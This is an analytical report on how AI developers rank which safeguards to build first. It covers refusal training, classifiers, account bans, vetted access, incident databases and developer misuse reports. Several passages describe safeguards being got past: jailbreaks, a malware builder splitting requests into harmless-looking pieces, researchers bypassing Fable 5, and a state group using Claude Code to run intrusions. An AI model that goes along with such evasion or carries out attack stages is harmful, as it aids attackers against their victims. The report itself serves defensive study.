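# Prioritizing AI safeguards by observed exploitation or by worst-case severity

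## Two ways to decide which safeguards come first

A company that releases an AI model has to expect that some people will use it to do harm, and that the model will sometimes cause harm nobody intended. A safeguard is any measure that makes such harm less likely or less severe. Large developers employ teams to build safeguards, but no team can build them all at once. Each team has a limited number of engineers and investigators, has to share limited computing power with the product, and can block only so many innocent requests before legitimate users give up. So the team has to decide which possible harms to address first.

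Rich companies face this scarcity too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the company released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by transferring staff from other teams. The transfers presumably delayed those people's previous work.

A team ranks failure modes, which are specific ways a model can cause or assist harm, through misuse or through its own behaviour. Examples include writing love letters for a fraudster and deleting a customer's database during a routine task. Exploitation-led ranking prioritizes the failure modes with the most documented real-world abuse or harm. Severity-led ranking prioritizes those with the most severe plausible outcome, whether or not it has ever occurred.

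The two rules can produce opposite orders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud operation that the company's investigators found in April 2026, in which a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps where Claude posed as human matches. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. In contrast, nobody has publicly documented a case in which AI successfully helped someone with a pathogen that could start a pandemic. Anthropic did find biologists using Claude for research on dangerous viruses, but it does not assert that they meant harm or read the cases as signs of an imminent threat. An exploitation-led team works on fraud first and may never reach the pathogen. A severity-led team starts with the pathogen because a pandemic could kill millions of people, which is worse than the money lost to a fraud network.

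### Four kinds of safeguard and what they cost

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, which makes it the natural first layer. However, it also leads the model to turn away some people with innocent reasons, and users can get around it with techniques called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes tests in which 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model that had only its built-in training. Patient users also get around safeguards outside the laboratory. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian builder of surveillance malware, but its safeguards worked less well once the builder split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces.

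A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden area. Anthropic's first version cut the 86% to 4.4%, but it used 23.7% more compute and caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), these drawbacks limited how far the system was practical to deploy. The successor adds about 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. Most of the compute saving comes from screening in two stages. A check that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a stronger classifier screens only the exchanges flagged by the first check. A team that ruled out a safeguard last year because it was too expensive may therefore need to reconsider it.

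Average refusal rates also obscure how unevenly refusals affect users. Developers often set a classifier to block requests that they know are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and nearly all of these refusals fall on people who work in the restricted field. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model. It accepted users' frustration because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Two months later an update cut these diversions by about 85%, though queries on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that diversions across all subjects happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. These diversions are a minor nuisance for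 most customers, but they affect most of what a virologist would use the product for.

Account investigation examines users rather than individual requests. Threat intelligence is the investigation, usually by the company that runs a system, of who misuses it, how and why. In the process Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes, investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. They then ban the accounts, use the findings in other safeguards and share them with governments and the public. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone. Investigations take skilled labour, and users lose some privacy because investigators need stored conversations to read. Forrester notes that Fable 5 came with mandatory 30-day storage of all traffic.

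Bans also come late, and banned users return. One operator who gave virologists covert access to Claude restored that access within days of a ban in May 2026. Another user lost their account after building a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service with Claude's help. The finished platform runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

The fourth kind limits access to vetted users. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 for everybody and as Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for security researchers because, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), risk depends on the user as well as the model. Individual applicants go through a government ID check, and since September 2026 they must also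 sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For biology, OpenAI asks applicants to prove an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Honest people lose out if they cannot supply such proof or if no scheme exists for them yet. When Anthropic offered academic laboratories credits for its models in August 2026, biologists and chemists could spend them only on the less capable Opus class.

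Classifiers, bans and vetting all depend on the developer running the model on machines it controls, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that developers cannot recall such models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily.

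### Why a ranking of risks is not a ranking of safeguards

Ranking failure modes does not settle which safeguard to build first, because safeguards and failure modes do not match one to one. A biology classifier covers one area, while Anthropic's investigators covered seven in their September 2026 report, from influence operations to software for rockets. Finding and closing reseller networks would help with the first item on both lists, because the dating-app studio and the people behind at least two of the five biology cases reached Claude through resellers that hid who the customer was. A team that ranked only harms could easily miss this, since unauthorized resale injures nobody directly and would rank low under either rule.

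One failure mode may also need several safeguards. Developers call this layering defence-in-depth, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that if one layer fails, another may still hold. On the dating apps, a classifier that read single conversations would have had little evidence of misuse, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app and no single exchange showed the deception or the money-making. In two of the biology cases, research on venoms and toxins went largely unblocked. Anthropic concluded that when the same science serves both medicine and weapons, a classifier alone cannot allow one and stop the other, and that the developer has to know who is asking.

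### The case for each rule

Documented abuse is a certain harm. People have already suffered from it, others are suffering now, and investigators know how the abuser did it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh builds on this in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), asking policymakers to foreground "the concrete safety risks we can already measure and reduce". Kasirzadeh argues that people who will never agree on the probability of human extinction can still agree that a financial model should resist manipulation. The essay also cites aviation as a precedent, since aircraft inspection grew into strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. Kasirzadeh would still keep unlikely catastrophes in view, but with less emphasis. Safeguards against documented abuse are also easier to evaluate, because a team that closes off a route to fraud can check whether fraud falls. No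 such decline can be observed for a harm that has never happened.

The severity-led side's best reply is to the argument from learning. Aviation could learn from crashes because the industry survived every one. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety reserve the word "existential" for harms from which humanity could never recover its potential, and they observe that nobody can learn from a failure of that kind. Taken strictly, this definition covers few failure modes. Even a disaster that strikes a tenth of the world's population falls into their "catastrophic" class, which allows eventual recovery.

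A safeguard built after a pathogen has escaped protects nobody from that pathogen. In 2025, several developers acted on this logic by adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

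### How often, how bad and how sure

Arguments between the two sides often confuse three questions: how often a harm occurs, how bad it can be, and how good the evidence is. "There is no evidence of AI-made pathogens" is a statement about the evidence, but people tend to hear it as a claim about how often the harm occurs. It has no bearing on how bad the harm can be.

The same international report treats the occurrence of AI-assisted scams as well documented but the data on their prevalence and severity as limited. So fraud ranks high under the exploitation-led rule more because it certainly happens than because anyone has a good count of victims. For pathogens, developers run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can perform the tasks that matter for a given harm. These give decent evidence of what a model could do but, as Anthropic concedes, cannot show that anyone would use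 that ability to make a weapon.

It is easy to confuse the evidence for a harm with its severity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sensibly rates the two separately for five broad areas of risk. But for misuse and crime, it lists the growing number of incidents under both, although that number measures frequency. A ranking that repeats this mistake counts the frequency of a common harm twice.

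Expected harm combines frequency and severity in one figure by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the size of its harm and adding the results. It does not reflect the quality of the evidence, so two failure modes can have the same expected harm even when one estimate is based on thousands of cases and the other on a guess.

### What the model adds, and who would notice

A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where the AI would help. Ranking safeguards by worst-case severity depends on threat models, because without one any failure mode can seem catastrophic. Developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which severe risks they track and which safeguards those risks trigger. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes these frameworks as based on plausible threat models with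 very high damage potential.

Who a safeguard lets through depends on which attacker it is designed to stop. Anthropic designed the classifier in the venom and toxin cases to keep novices away from *known* biological weapons, so it intentionally let through professional researchers working on new compounds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes companies for often not specifying whether the attacker they have in mind is a novice or an expert, and warns that tests that neglect experts can underestimate the danger.

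Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with the model than with other available tools. Anthropic's investigators judge it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu in mammals, but classifiers had limited the work to the company's weakest models. The investigators judged the uplift to be mainly clerical.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied the idea to openly released models, but it also works for individual safeguards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls. Anthropic then tested other models,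 including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the gap in Fable 5's safeguards added very little risk. Anthropic closed the gap anyway, with a new classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

Most evaluations of open-weight models still lack a systematic comparison of this kind, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that such comparisons can also mislead, because if a developer compares each new model only with earlier AI, every step looks small while the total danger grows. One remedy, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adopts, is to estimate the harm that would occur with no AI at all and count only what AI adds. Exploitation-led ranking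 needs the same correction, because a tally of frauds that involved a model includes frauds that would have happened without it.

An incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and it enters the record only if somebody notices it. Detection probability, the chance that an abuse would be noticed and recorded if it took place, varies greatly. A person who loses money has a reason to complain. If a customer's contract forbids the developer to store conversations, investigators have little to read, which is one reason OpenAI may restrict its more permissive cyber models in such settings. If someone runs a downloaded model at home, the developer has no records to examine. An exploitation-led ranking can therefore place two failure modes far apart even when they have the same number of real victims, because one is easier to detect.

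## Collecting the public record of AI harm

Ranking safeguards by observed exploitation requires a list of harms that have already happened, and several organisations publish one. Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in 2018, modelling it on aviation accident records, and volunteers and editors have since filled it, mostly with news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger collection that software compiles from the news. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify each one by type and severity.

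A safeguards team can look up counts in all three within an hour. What the counts mean depends on how the entries got there.

### From a news story to a database entry

Incident 901 in the AI Incident Database concerns a French interior decorator who believed for 18 months that she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt. According to the summary reproduced in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), scammers allegedly sent her AI-manipulated selfies from fake accounts, and she reportedly divorced her husband and transferred $850,000 for the actor's supposed kidney treatment. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) contains the current rules for handling such a story.

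Someone first has to read the story and submit it. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most of these contributors come across stories in their ordinary reading rather than by searching systematically. The submitter enters the article's address, author, dates and full text in a form. At this stage the article is only a "report", a piece of evidence, and one incident can have dozens of reports.

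An editor then checks for five things: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a role for that system in causing the harm, real harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To assess the system's role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. This takes some judgment in the Pitt case, because romance fraud is much older than image generators. Material that describes a danger without a qualifying event, such as a paper on a theoretical attack, goes into a separate class called "issues".

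Under the rule on near misses, a case counts if a bank employee stops a victim from paying a voice-cloning scammer, but usually not if the AI system's own safeguard stops the harm. Abuse that a developer's classifiers block therefore usually goes unrecorded, and a type of abuse with a strong safeguard against it looks rarer than one with a weak safeguard, even if just as many people attempt both. A team that moved staff away from the well-guarded type because the database showed few cases could weaken the safeguard that was keeping the count low.

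Next the editor searches for existing entries. If a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's notice concerns the same event, the editor adds it to the existing incident. A new event involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm can become a "variant" of a known incident. Any other event gets a new incident number. A scam campaign with many targets may count as one incident if the same people ran it with the same tools. Editors add separate entries only for episodes that have their own documentation and are useful to find separately.

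Finally, the editor writes a neutral summary of about 500 characters, using "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are disputed, and tags the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. In a case like Pitt's, the deployers are scammers, and often nobody knows whose image generator they used. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess the developer from a tool's style or market share. A developer that searches the database for its own name will therefore miss any abuse of its models that nobody traced back to it.

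An entry records an event, which can have one victim or thousands. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The editors could not say exactly when the incident began or ended, and each family's case could have been a separate incident, but the database records the scandal as one. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many people lost money in the 21 entries on deepfake investment scams in the United States in 2025, and it gave a range of 23 to 970,166.

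### The OECD monitor and the MIT tracker

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news articles rather than submitted reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a commercial news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Language models then sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news.

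This produces far more entries. Around the middle of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. In early December the OECD site showed about 19,533 incidents and hazards together, roughly 5,000 more than the mid-year total. The AI Incident Database added only 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

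Much of the difference comes from repetition. The monitor uses a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event that appear further apart can become separate entries. It also picks up trend pieces that describe no single event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and trend pieces left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. A team that relied on the raw entries would have seen a nearly tenfold rise instead of an increase from one case to three.

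The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to its page *How is AI harming us?*. A language model assigns each incident to one of seven risk domains and 24 subdomains, records whether the harm was intentional, and rates ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* summarises an earlier version, in which malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious-actor incidents (77%). On the current page, malicious actors still rank first and AI system failures second, and fraud makes up the vast majority of the malicious cases. Fraud's share of reported incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices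 or images.

An exploitation-led team that took its order straight from the tracker would put deepfake fraud first by a wide margin.

The severity scores are much less reliable than the incident counts, though they seem to be what those who prioritize by worst-case severity need. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their harm ratings agreed at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Several language models matched or beat that figure when the researchers compared them with the experts' final consensus, which is encouraging for automation but sets a low bar. Some types of harm also hardly appear in the scores. In an earlier version, only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Filtering for levels 4 and 5 ("severe" and "catastrophic") is a reasonable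 way to choose which entries to read in full, but a poor way to rank them.

Relabelling can also shift the totals. In the earlier version, 35% of incidents were classed as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, compared with 26% in the current one. The tracker grew from about 1,200 incidents to 1,600 in between, so both shares come to roughly 420 incidents. It seems likelier that older incidents moved to another class than that almost none of the 400 or so newer ones was high-risk, since the initiative announced in June 2026 that it would reclassify the whole set with a different model and new instructions.

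### Which way each bias pushes a ranking

Richards and colleagues point out that news editors choose surprising or controversial stories, so a ranking based on news reports tends to place sudden harm to an identifiable person above slow, diffuse harm. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

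The press reports a new kind of abuse more when it first appears and less once it becomes routine. TIME noted that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, which may reflect less harm or less press interest in harms already covered. Reports of fraud have not fallen in the same way, perhaps because each scam impersonates a different famous person.

Richards and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, which lowers the rank of abuse in other languages. This is a particular problem for scams, which often exploit people and institutions that only locals trust (AI Incident Database, 2026). If a model's safeguards work worse in Tagalog than in English, this record is unlikely to reveal it.

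Famous companies get more coverage. Of the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, 35% involved one of 16 large technology firms as developer or deployer, and 41 were Tesla crashes. The same failure ranks higher in a well-known product than in software a small business built on someone else's model. The interests of individual contributors have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this cluster partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

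Editors do not decide whether an allegation is true. A lawsuit that blames a chatbot for a death counts as one incident, the same as a court's finding of fault. This raises the counts for failure modes that are easy to allege, such as deepfake videos. A team can correct for some of this by reading the reports and separating official findings and company admissions from disputed claims.

None of the databases records how often people use AI without harm, so heavy use alone can make a system look dangerous. US regulators recorded 537 crashes of self-driving vehicles with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven grew from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles. The total indicates how much harm is left to prevent, and the rate helps a safeguards team judge whether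 existing safeguards are working.

Companies keep many incidents to themselves. McGregor, the database's founder, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a firm that documents harm from its own AI may be creating evidence for people who later sue it. The firms that best understand a failure are therefore the most reluctant to describe it. As a result, the public record undercounts failures inside businesses, such as an AI agent damaging a company's records, relative to harms to members of the public who talk to reporters. Developers also see misuse of their own systems that never reaches the press.

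Other harms go unrecorded because nobody connects them with AI. The FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, while the AI Incident Database had 21 entries on deepfake investment scams. Complaints also badly undercount this fraud, even though it is the best-recorded category of AI harm. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If the same share applied to these 2025 cases, 4,400 complaints would correspond to about 92,000 victims.

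Differences in detection probability grow with each step between a harm and the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and the report must then be captured by the database and fall within its scope. Because the losses compound, a harm with an 80% chance of passing each filter, for example, would reach the database in 26% of cases, while one with a 50% chance would reach it in 1.6%. Two equally common failure modes with these chances would appear in the record at a ratio of about 17 to 1.

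### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Epidemiologists who face incomplete records use a method called capture–recapture, which estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two lists. Suppose that one database lists 400 incidents of some kind, another lists 300, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 60 of the first one's 400, or 15%. If it catches 15% of all such incidents, then its own 300 are 15% of the total, which makes the total

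400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000.

The two lists together name 640 different incidents (400 + 300 − 60), so about 1,360 are missing from both.

The calculation works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor do not meet this condition. Both rely on news, and Mengesha and colleagues think the two lists' sources probably overlap substantially.

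An incident that never reaches the news cannot appear on either list. Suppose 5,000 incidents took place and newspapers covered 2,000 of them. If one database independently picks up 20% of the covered incidents (400) and the other picks up 15% (300), they share 3%, or 60. The formula gives 2,000 again. It would still give 2,000 if 50,000 incidents had taken place and newspapers had covered the same 2,000, because it estimates only the number that newspapers covered.

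The formula underestimates even that number when some stories are much more prominent than others. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 covered incidents are headline news and the other 1,500 appear only in local or trade papers. The first database includes half of the headline incidents and a tenth of the rest, or 250 + 150 = 400. The second includes 40% of the headline incidents and one in fifteen of the rest, or 200 + 100 = 300. The lists are as long as before, but they now share about 100 headline incidents and 10 others. The formula gives 400 × 300 / 110, or about 1,090, which is just over half of the incidents newspapers covered and about a fifth of the 5,000 that occurred.

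Matching errors, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If an analyst fails to recognise 20 of the original 60 shared incidents because the titles and dates differ, the estimate rises to 400 × 300 / 40 = 3,000. Duplicate entries in the OECD monitor also inflate it. A team trying the method should therefore clean both lists first, and preferably draw the second from a source other than the news, such as fraud complaints or insurance claims. The MIT tracker cannot be the second list because its incidents come from the AI Incident Database.

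### What a ranking can take from the record

The databases help most when a team is still listing its failure modes. One well-documented incident shows that a harm can happen outside a laboratory, and a series of variants shows that it recurs. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database reported a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A team whose list covered only what chatbots write would have had good reason to add agent failures. Once duplicates and doubtful allegations are removed, the number of recorded cases is also a lower bound on the harm.

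Rates and trends require more than incident counts. The OECD's analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which measures attention. To get closer to measuring danger, Mengesha and colleagues start with a question in a fixed form, asking how many people in a given group with a given exposure to AI suffer a given harm in a given period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, using official data where available and indirect evidence or expert judgment otherwise. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they decline to answer.

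The comparison sorts each question into one of four trajectories. A harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "receding" if both fall. It is "mitigating" if more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm, and "concentrating" if fewer are exposed but each exposure does more. A simulation carries the uncertainty of the estimates through to the result, which gives a weight for each trajectory and one for "unclassifiable".

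For self-driving vehicles, the method assigns 91% to mitigating. For chatbots and self-harm, it assigns 59% to mitigating, 32% to unclassifiable and 10% to escalating. The researchers estimate that US conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's published percentages to every other chatbot. A favourable trajectory is still no reason to give a safeguard lower priority, since the estimated number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million while the trend was classed as mitigating.

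The result was unclassifiable for deepfake investment scams and for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts mostly go unreported, so nobody can calculate harm per attempt. This seriously limits ranking safeguards by observed exploitation, because fraud dominates the public record but the record cannot establish whether a typical scam attempt has become more dangerous.

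Rare catastrophes are mostly outside the record by design. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, forecasts, failures confined to testing, and demonstrations without a victim are presumed not to be incidents. A laboratory result showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen would normally be classed as an issue at most. The OECD monitor includes hazards, but only those that reach the news. Its newest entry in early December 2026 was a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse worldwide. An entry like that gives a team that prioritizes by severity no information about how likely the collapse is or which safeguard would prevent it.

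## Reading developers' reports on misuse of their models

Companies that run AI models can see misuse that journalists and regulators never hear about. When somebody uses a hosted chatbot to prepare a break-in, the developer often has a record of the conversation, even if the break-in fails and the intended victim never learns of it. Several developers now publish some of what their investigators find. For a team that ranks safeguards by observed exploitation, these reports cover some of the misuse missing from the incident databases. But developers decide which accounts to investigate and which cases to publish, so a count of published cases needs as much correction as a count of news stories.

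### From a suspicious account to a published case

An investigation often begins with an alert from an automated safeguard, and sometimes with a tip from an outsider. Anthropic found a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a repeat offender on ChatGPT, and Anthropic then found the same kind of activity on Claude. One user there was producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of 50.

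The investigators next work out what the user was trying to do and which other accounts or websites belong to the same operation. A social media company usually notices a propaganda campaign once its posts are circulating, but a model developer may see the operators while they are still choosing targets and drafting material. After the material leaves the model, the developer has to rely on public sources and other companies' data to follow it.

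Who was responsible is often the least certain part of a misuse report. Anthropic linked one campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. It had only low confidence that the person who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. In the Kenyan case, it never established who was behind the posts. A safeguards team often doesn't need to know who was responsible, because it mainly needs to know what the person wanted from the model and what would have stopped them.

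Finally, the company bans the accounts and uses the operation's patterns of behavior to build new automated detections. According to SecurityBrief, Google similarly disabled accounts and other assets tied to several hacking campaigns and used what it learned to adjust its models' safety systems.

### Three operations and their reach

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

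A French digital advertising agency ran one of the largest operations by volume, using Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites. It also ran 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others that posted comments. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and changed its political position to suit the paying client. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers, and Anthropic put the network in Category Two.

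The operation in the Central African Republic used a single Claude account, held by a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui. The user produced daily pro-Russian material for a local FM station, along with employment contracts that required staff to be loyal to Russia. When the user asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them, Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. Telegram channels and local news outlets spread the station's output, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. The advertising agency would rank far above the radio station by number of articles or accounts, but the station probably reached many more people.

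The third operation was a hacking campaign by one French-speaking activist in the spring of 2026 against European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist also built a search service on the dark web where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

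An operation that reaches few people can still be dangerous. Anthropic says it disrupted the advertising agency's network before the sites could build a real audience, so nobody knows how many readers they would have found in another year.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies cannot establish which kinds of abuse are common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to doing so for hacking. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards caught some of the accounts, and investigators found others. The sample excludes accounts banned in that period that lacked enough detail to classify.

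The researchers summarized each account's activity and picked out the methods from the summary. They matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 broader aims, called tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data. This gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics. The median account used the model for 16 different techniques. Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, combining the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

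Most of the activity was preparation. The records of 560 accounts, or 67%, included writing malware, and 65% sought help disguising files or code. Far fewer accounts, 54, used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Lateral movement made up 0.7% of the observations, or roughly 97 out of 13,873.

Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues found that no other technique identified high-risk attackers as well. The signs that investigators usually rely on were much less useful. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Whether people used the chat interface, the programming interface or a coding agent made no measurable difference.

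This is the study's most useful finding for ranking safeguards. A team that went by the number of observations would have worked on malware writing first and might never have reached lateral movement. But lateral movement, though rare, happens when an attacker is already inside somebody's network, while much of the malware may never reach a victim. Both appear in the same record of real misuse, so a team can correct the order without imagining any new catastrophe. Anthropic has done something similar by extending its detection to techniques that go with high scores.

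This comparison is partly circular, though. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's own score gives its highest risk weight to a group of activities that includes lateral movement. If an account's score rises because it moved through a network, a high average for such accounts is partly built in. The researchers took technical skill out of the score before measuring how well skill predicted the rest, but they describe no equivalent check for lateral movement. A better test would compare the 54 accounts with the others on something outside the score, such as the share with a confirmed victim.

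Even if the marker is sound, it is only a tendency among accounts, and a gap of about ten points leaves room for many exceptions. It may also become less useful, because Guru and colleagues expect work inside networks to become ordinary. They expect the best sign of danger will then be the software that attackers build around a model to chain the stages of an attack together. The highest-scoring attacker in the study, a group, had already built such software. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

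### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work with less effort, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The bans included about 50 accounts at medium risk or above for every 100 low-risk ones in the first six months, and about 128 in the second six months. Better detection could explain this whole change, even if no attacker had changed their behaviour, if investigators had become roughly 2.5 times better at finding riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. An equal improvement for every type of account would have raised the number of bans without changing the shares.

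A 2.5-fold shift is large but not absurd for a company that was building detection aimed at serious attackers. The way the researchers chose accounts could also add to the shift, since people who work inside a network for days probably leave more detail to classify than people who ask for one script.

The mix of techniques changed in the direction that Guru and colleagues describe. Searching for user accounts on a compromised system rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%, while building attack tools fell 12% and phishing fell 8.6%. Better detection of live intrusions would produce the same pattern, so these figures alone cannot show whether attackers changed their behavior. The case that they did depends more on evidence from outside Anthropic's own accounts.

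### From a concern in tests to working intrusions

For several years, the evidence that a model could carry out a network intrusion came mainly from laboratory tests, while real attackers seemed to use AI as a writing and coding aid. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) still described people who added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. Early the next month, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported a shift from using AI for productivity to using malware that relied on AI during live operations and could change its behaviour while running.

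Later that November, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. The attackers had connected Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to ordinary security-testing tools. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude carried out many stages of the attack itself and decided in real time what to do and which data to collect. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. This is the group mentioned earlier that used 30 techniques, and it received the maximum risk score of 100.

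A team that prioritizes by worst-case severity could have anticipated this from test results and started work early, while a team that prioritizes by observed exploitation would have had almost nothing to act on until the campaign was under way.

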